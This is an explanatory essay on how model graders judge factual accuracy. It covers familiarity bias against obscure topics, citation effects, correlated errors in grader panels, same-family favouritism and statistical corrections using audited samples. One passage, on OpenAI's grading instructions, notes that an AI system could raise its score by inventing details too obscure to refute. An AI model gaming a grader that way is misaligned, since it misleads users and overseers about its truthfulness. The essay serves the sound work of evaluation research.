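Telling graders to accept only claims they can verify would penalise obscure truths. Suppose a grader following this rule can verify 90% of true claims about famous subjects and 30% of true claims about obscure ones. If an AI system is right 80% of the time on both, the grader will accept 72% of its claims about famous subjects and 24% of those about obscure ones. The grader never accepts a false claim, so a developer who checked only for accepted falsehoods would think it was perfect.

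A reference profile narrows this gap but does not close it. If an AI system states a true fact missing from the profile, the grader may recognise it when the subject is famous but has to withhold credit when the subject is obscure. This matters less for NameRank, since one verified fact is enough and models usually answer "unknown" when asked about, for example, medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A truthfulness score counts every claim, so it is safer to keep the strict standard for "true" but record unconfirmed claims as "unable to verify" rather than false.

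### Supplying evidence

Graders rely less on memory when they are given evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a test in which three model graders checked claims with and without the source that the claims were supposed to match. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the worst result with the source was far better than the best result without it. Some of this gain was inevitable because the labels recorded errors against the same source.

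In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had found didn't give the cost. A grader that saw only this careful-sounding reply found no error in three attempts. When its prompt included the passages, the grader pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the grader found 98% of the errors that it found with the full source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. This could affect obscure subjects most, because a search for a little-known musician, for example, is more likely to return a page about someone else with the same name. A grader that relies on that page will reject true claims.

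Requiring citations from graders helps a little. When the graders in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* had to cite a numbered sentence of the source for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A developer could also require citations for acceptances. This would make claims with no available evidence harder to accept, whereas requiring citations for complaints makes them harder to reject.

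A grader that can't open the citations in an AI system's answer may treat them as a sign of quality. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons between pairs of answers to scientific questions, allowing for differences in length and content. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of an answer's sources raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points among human researchers, who could consult the sources, and by 5.2 to 7.5 points among four model graders, which could not.

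The prompt told the models to consider "appropriate use of citations", so some preference is unsurprising. But a grader can give credit for a varied list of references without being able to check whether any of them supports the answer.

### When reputable sources support a false claim

Even a grader that opens the sources can make mistakes. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, a summer fellowship project, Dunn looked for a checking procedure that would almost never let a person accept a false claim. He tried four, each stricter than the last. The first required one reputable source, the second a more reputable one, the third several reputable sources, and the fourth several plus another that the evaluator had found independently. He then made up false claims designed to pass these checks.

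The one claim that passed all four was that scientists "have conclusively shown the existence of precognition", the supposed paranormal ability to foresee events. Dunn found direct or indirect support in a dictionary of the unexplained, a Canadian news article, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics at respectable institutions. Several of these looked reputable even on fairly close inspection. An evaluator who searched for another source would probably have found more support, because supportive material made up most of the top results in several search engines.

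Dunn suspects that the word "precognition" is part of the cause. Believers in the paranormal use it more than sceptics do, so a search for it mostly finds believers' writing. This can happen even if the grader knows nothing about the subject. The wording of the claim determines which evidence the search finds, so a second or third source from the same search adds little. These sources were separate works rather than duplicated reports, so removing copies would not have helped.

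This extreme example shows that the procedures can fail, but not how often. Dunn was trying to make them fail and counted a source as supportive whenever someone could reasonably read it that way. An evaluator who compared the wording more strictly might have rejected the claim, since a source that describes some positive experiments doesn't support "conclusively". An evaluator could also search for the claim's negation, using critics' terms such as "failed replication".

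An earlier procedure for human raters, written for OpenAI's WebGPT, let them accept some claims as common sense or common knowledge. Dunn dropped these categories because people differ widely in what they consider common knowledge. The exemption would also make the rules favor familiar claims, because raters would accept claims that sounded well known without a source and demand sources for the rest.

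### How laboratories grade factual errors

AI companies now use model graders with web search for much of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes two tests that used such graders. In one, the grader looked for errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. People independently checked some of the claims in those answers and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

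An agreement of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people and the grader each said "true". If people accepted 90% of the claims and the grader accepted 80%, their verdicts would agree 74% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements is better evidence that the grader was useful, but it misses any falsehood that both accepted. The card gives one figure for all topics, so readers can't tell whether agreement was lower on obscure ones.

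For the other test, OpenAI published the full instructions. The model o3 listed the factual claims in an answer, then checked them in groups of ten, with up to three web searches per claim. It marked each claim "true", "false" or "unsure" and had to give web addresses and excerpts as evidence. Before marking a claim false, it had to explain how the evidence contradicted both the claim and the original answer.

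These instructions include several of the remedies above, but grading could still differ by topic. Three searches will settle most questions about the French Revolution but fewer about the tax records of medieval Burgundy, so "unsure" verdicts should be more common on obscure subjects. OpenAI reports the share of claims with errors but doesn't explain how it counts "unsure" verdicts. If only "false" counts as an error, an AI system can improve its score by inventing details too obscure to refute.

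OpenAI's 2026 cards report results on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error. According to the GPT-5.5 card, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. If 5% of claims are wrong and an answer contains 20 of them, about 64% of answers will have at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. If 4% are wrong and an answer contains 25, the figure is still about 64%. If an AI system has more to say about familiar subjects, scoring whole answers will penalize those subjects more than scoring individual claims will.

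OpenAI reported how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged, both for GPT-5.6 and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The sections on factual errors in all three 2026 cards give no new figure for the grader's agreement with people. Elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI acknowledges that the model it used to detect fabricated facts in simulated conversations had relatively low precision, so many of its alarms were false. OpenAI had earlier suspected that removing users' personal details from conversations caused such false alarms, perhaps because the altered details no longer matched anything the grader could confirm.

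Anthropic also tests its models on factual questions without letting them search. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and that its net score was slightly lower. Counting refusals separately from incorrect answers distinguishes cautious models from mistaken ones.

Graders cannot correct for the way flagged conversations are selected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that any new model should have a small advantage on them, because they are cases where earlier models failed. The selection also depends on users noticing errors, which they are presumably more likely to do on subjects they know. A false date in the French Revolution therefore has a better chance of entering the test than a false tax record from Burgundy. Some users may also flag correct statements that contradict a popular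 myth. To measure truthfulness on obscure subjects, a developer would have to sample claims about them deliberately instead of waiting for complaints.

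## Combining graders and correcting their scores

A developer can combine the verdicts of several graders, or measure how often the graders err and adjust the score. Combining verdicts cancels out mistakes that graders make independently. Adjusting the score can also remove a bias that all the graders share, but only if the developer has measured that bias on each topic.

### What averaging and voting remove

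Suppose n graders score the same claims, their errors have equal variance, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

times the variance of one grader's score. For five graders with a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. Since 1/0.68 is about 1.5, the five are worth about 1.5 independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation can never raise this above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

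Averaging graders' scores does not remove a bias they all share. If every grader accepts 40% of false claims on familiar topics and 20% on unfamiliar ones, the average acceptance rates for false claims are still 40% and 20%.

A majority vote can lower or raise the rate at which a panel accepts false claims. If five independent graders each accept 40% of false claims, at least three of them will accept a false claim 32% of the time. If each accepts 60%, the majority will accept 68%. Voting therefore makes a panel less accurate than a single grader on any kind of falsehood that most of its members believe.

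The table applies a majority vote to five independent graders with the error rates from the opening example, where half the claims are true.

| | Familiar topics: one grader | Familiar topics: majority of five | Unfamiliar topics: one grader | Unfamiliar topics: majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 99% | 70% | 84% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 32% | 20% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 84% | 75% | 89% |
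| Share reported true | 65% | 65% | 45% | 45% |

The panel is clearly more accurate than a single grader, but the false gap between the topics is still about 20 points. Requiring four of five votes would widen the gap slightly, because the panel would then report 50% of familiar claims and 27% of unfamiliar ones as true. With 25 independent graders and a simple majority, the gap would shrink to about 9 points, but independent graders are hard to find.

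### How independent are model graders?

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, their panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large model, showed less bias towards its members' own answers, and cost less than a seventh as much. However, a panel that does better than one large model may still do no better than its own best member.

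Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, made that harder comparison, between a panel and its best member. Nine models from seven families answered three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent graders. On one set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to the more accurate models helped little.

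Agreement among all nine models was also weaker evidence of a right answer than it seems. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the first set, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

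Newer models are more accurate, but their errors seem to overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for models that score answers.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Equivalent number of independent graders | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
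| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Adding the small models made the panel's errors much less correlated, but its majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three strong models alone. Less correlated errors help only if the added graders are also accurate enough. On a second set of pairs, which were about safety, the strong models lost most of their advantage, and the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three strong models.

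Mistakes in the answer key could explain much of the overlap on RewardBench. Suppose three models are each right 97% of the time and err independently, but 5% of the key's answers are wrong. Each model would then appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59, close to what Hossain and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that key errors caused the overlap, but anyone measuring shared errors among very accurate graders needs an even more accurate key.

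The same caution applies to a result in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where the median score of three language models repeated another grader's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items where that grader was confidently wrong. This three-model jury also never beat the most accurate single grader, although choosing that grader on the same test gave it an advantage.

Other results favour panels. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent graders, but it still did better than every individual member. *LLMs as a Jury* used agreement between different models to choose among 12 answers that one model had written to each problem. On one set of problems, this method was 56.7% accurate, compared with 36.7% for choosing the writing model's most frequent answer. On hard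 science questions, the gain was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

Shared errors also affect how certain a developer can be about a score. When ten graders make the same errors, their votes on 100 claims carry less information than 1,000 independent observations would. When Hossain and colleagues treated votes as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair of answers once. A developer testing for a gap between familiar and unfamiliar topics should therefore count each claim once, however many graders voted on it.

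### Preference for models of the same family

Panels can also favour AI systems that are related to their members. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A model from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. Each model judged answers from its own family against those of the other families, but never its own answers against those of another model in its family.

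Awuni and colleagues tested whether graders favor their own family's answers by comparing how much support different graders gave the same family's answers. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, while the other three graders gave them 42.1%. All four graders favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers is misleading, because some families write better answers. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly biased at all.

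Familiar wording may explain much of graders' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, graders assigned about twice the probability to words in their own family's answers as to words in other families' answers. When the researchers adjusted for this, the measured preference fell by 61%. They warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, since an answer could be both easier to predict and better.

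When one grader on a panel came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, the panel reached a different outcome from a balanced four-family panel in 18.5% of cases. Favouritism does not explain all of these differences, because just removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. The study also measured which answers graders preferred, not whether they judged them true. It still gives a good reason to draw graders from several families when comparing AI systems.

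Balancing the mix of model families among graders will not even out their familiarity with different topics. Four companies can train their models on much the same articles about the French Revolution and have equally little to train them on about medieval Burgundy.

### Choosing graders with different knowledge

A model's maker is only a rough guide to the mistakes it will share with other models. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so a model from a new family added more than a new prompt for the same model. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations within families on one dataset but not on another. In an extreme case from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both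 got wrong.

A panel meant to reduce familiarity bias needs members that know different things. A developer could include a specialist in the subject, a model that performs well in the language of the original records, or graders that search different archives. The developer should then use claims with known answers to test whether the graders' errors differ on unfamiliar topics. The average correlation across all topics could be low even if some graders make the same errors on a few of them.

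In one experiment by Hossain and colleagues, this problem made a panel look better even though its majority decisions had become less reliable. The researchers reversed the reference answers on pairs where a particular group of graders had strongly supported the original reference answer, so that these graders now failed together. The calculated number of independent graders rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

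Even with a well-chosen panel, a majority vote can reject a true claim that one grader knows is true. The grader described earlier accepted only 28% of true claims about obscure subjects, because it knew the answer for 20% of them and rarely said "true" otherwise. If three such graders know the answers independently of one another, their majority accepts only 19%, because the two that don't know often outvote the one that does.

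If graders instead answer "unable to verify" when they don't know, and the panel accepts any claim that at least one grader has verified, it will accept 49% of the true claims. But a single overconfident grader would then decide the verdict, so the developer should require evidence with each "true" or "false".

### The surprisingly popular answer

A panel's majority vote can be wrong because a false claim feels familiar, even if a sizeable minority knows the right answer. For example, many people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

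In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find that minority. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of people say yes to the Philadelphia question and predict that 70% of people will agree. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know how famous Philadelphia is, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is 74% yes and 26% no. Since 40% actually said no, "no" is surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it, which is the right answer.

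The method relies on informed people knowing why others go wrong. It can also overturn a correct majority. If 90% of people correctly say that Boston is the capital of Massachusetts, but on average they predicted that 95% would, the method picks "no" because it got 10% of the vote instead of the predicted 5%. The method also can't correct a misconception that everyone believes, because no prediction can be higher than 100%.

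Researchers have begun to adapt the rule to language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes a version that calculates the expected vote from how likely one model is to give a certain answer when another has given a particular one, so the models don't have to predict each other's answers. These probabilities can be estimated from earlier votes, without an answer key.

Suppose a panel of five truthfulness graders votes on a claim. When one grader votes "true", any other votes "true" 90% of the time, and when one votes "false", any other still votes "true" 50% of the time. If three graders vote "true", the formula gives an expected 3.7 "true" votes. Three is fewer than expected, so the verdict is "false". Four "true" votes also fall short, because the expected number is then 4.1. The claim is accepted only if all five graders vote "true".

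Graders with these probabilities say "true" about 83% of the time. A stricter rule is useful if the graders are lenient, but if 83% of the claims really are true, it may reject many of them because of one mistaken dissent. The votes alone don't show which is so. Using the same probabilities for all topics would also be a mistake if the graders are lenient only on familiar ones.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tried another version on three models that marked student work. Because the original method needs a large panel, the researchers averaged the models' predicted distributions of marks and chose the mark with the most weight. They treat the results as exploratory. This version also leaves out the comparison between predictions and actual votes, so it would choose "yes" with the predictions in the Philadelphia example.

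No study appears to have tested whether either version reduces familiarity bias in model graders. A good first test would use misconceptions that only some of the graders on a panel believe. It would also include equally familiar true claims, to measure how often the rule overturns a correct majority.

### Correcting scores with an audited sample

A panel can agree closely and still be biased. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models from different companies scored other models' diagnoses. The three graders agreed so closely that using the mean or the median of their scores made little difference, but they were consistently stricter than panels of medical experts. The researchers later calibrated the models' scores against 300 expert scores.

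For true-or-false verdicts, the correction is simple. The developer has people with good sources check a sample of claims, then works out the grader's hit rate H and false acceptance rate F on that sample. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reported share, pH + (1 − p)F, gives

true share = (reported share − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model graders and show how to calculate its margin of error. The formula stays valid if the share of true claims differs between the audited sample and the main test, as long as H and F are the same in both.

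Familiarity bias means that H and F differ between topics, so the correction has to use separate rates for each:

| | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported share | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Corrected with each topic's own rates | (0.65 − 0.40)/0.50 = 50% | (0.45 − 0.20)/0.50 = 50% | 0 |
| Corrected with pooled rates, H = 0.8 and F = 0.3 | (0.65 − 0.30)/0.50 = 70% | (0.45 − 0.30)/0.50 = 30% | 40 points |

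The pooled correction doubles the false gap because it uses the same H and F for both topics, which divides the reported gap by H − F, or 0.5 here. Correcting with the wrong rates can therefore produce a larger error than leaving the scores uncorrected.

### Error rates in different subjects

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a grader's error rates vary. Mistral Large read an AI system's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, with the final answer removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table shows its results for answers by Gemma 3, a small Google model.

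| Subject | H | F | Reported share correct | True share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89% | 49% | 78% | 74% |
| Biology | 75% | 65% | 70% | 77% |
| Law | 86% | 72% | 72% | 33% |

Gemma 3 was right less than half as often in law as in biology, but the reported shares made it look slightly better at law. Fiedler didn't measure familiarity, and the subjects differ in many other ways, such as difficulty. Still, a distortion this large shows why scores for different subjects can't be compared directly.

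A grader's error rates can also depend on which AI system it is grading. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers but 99% of those from Qwen 2.5, another small model. Gemma 3 was 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put it 13 points behind. Correcting the scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points.

Developers may want to reuse error rates in this way to save money. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. The researchers measured the grader's error rates on a sample that contained no pairs of two human-written comments. They assumed that the same rates applied to such pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested. Applying rates measured on well-known subjects to obscure ones would be at least as risky.

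### The cost of an audit

Auditing each topic separately soon requires many audited claims. Suppose a developer audits 100 true and 100 false claims on each kind of topic in the opening example, and the grader then marks a very large number of claims. The corrected share will have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points for familiar topics and 12 for unfamiliar ones. The margin for the difference between them is about 16 points, so 400 audited claims would not rule out a real gap of 15 points. Ten topics would require 2,000 audited claims for the same precision on each.

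The margin grows as H gets closer to F, because the formula divides by H − F. Halving H − F roughly doubles the margin, and restoring the original margin takes about four times as many audited claims. If H equals F, the grader's verdicts contain no information about truth and no correction is possible.

The topic of law in Fiedler's study comes close to this. H and F were only 14 points apart, and the correction estimated the true share at 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 38%. The true share was 33%. So even a correction that uses the right topic's error rates can produce a nearly useless estimate.

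It may then be better to rely on people's verdicts alone. If people checked a random sample of 200 claims per topic in the opening example, the margin of error for each topic would be about 7 points, smaller than the margin after correcting the model's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated that if half the claims are true and a model grader is equally good at recognising true and false ones, it must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on using its human auditors' verdicts alone. None of the seven models they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test.

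Another method, PPI++, starts with the share of audited claims that people found true, then adjusts it according to whether the grader accepts a larger share of claims in the full set than in the audited sample. The less informative the grader is, the smaller the adjustment. For law, this gave Fiedler an estimate of 37%, much closer to the real 33%. But in biology it put Gemma 3 about 14 points ahead of Qwen 2.5, when the real lead was 5 points. PPI++ also needs an audited sample that represents the claims in each topic, so it can't use an old audit of another system as easily.

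Combining graders can make the correction more precise. In the opening example, taking the majority verdict of five independent graders increases H − F on familiar topics from 50 to 67 points, which reduces the margin of error from about 11 points to 7 with the same audit. Real panels will gain less, because their members share errors. The developer should measure H and F for the panel's final verdict, since the rates of its individual members don't show how often they fail together.

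A corrected score can be no more accurate than the audit behind it. Suppose half the claims on both familiar and unfamiliar topics are true, and the auditors recognise every true one. If they also accept 10% of the false claims on familiar topics, perhaps because they share the grader's misconceptions, the corrected score there will be 55%. If they accept no false claims on unfamiliar topics, the score there will be 50%, leaving a false gap of 5 points. Auditors therefore need to check familiar claims against sources as carefully as unfamiliar ones, even when they feel sure of them.
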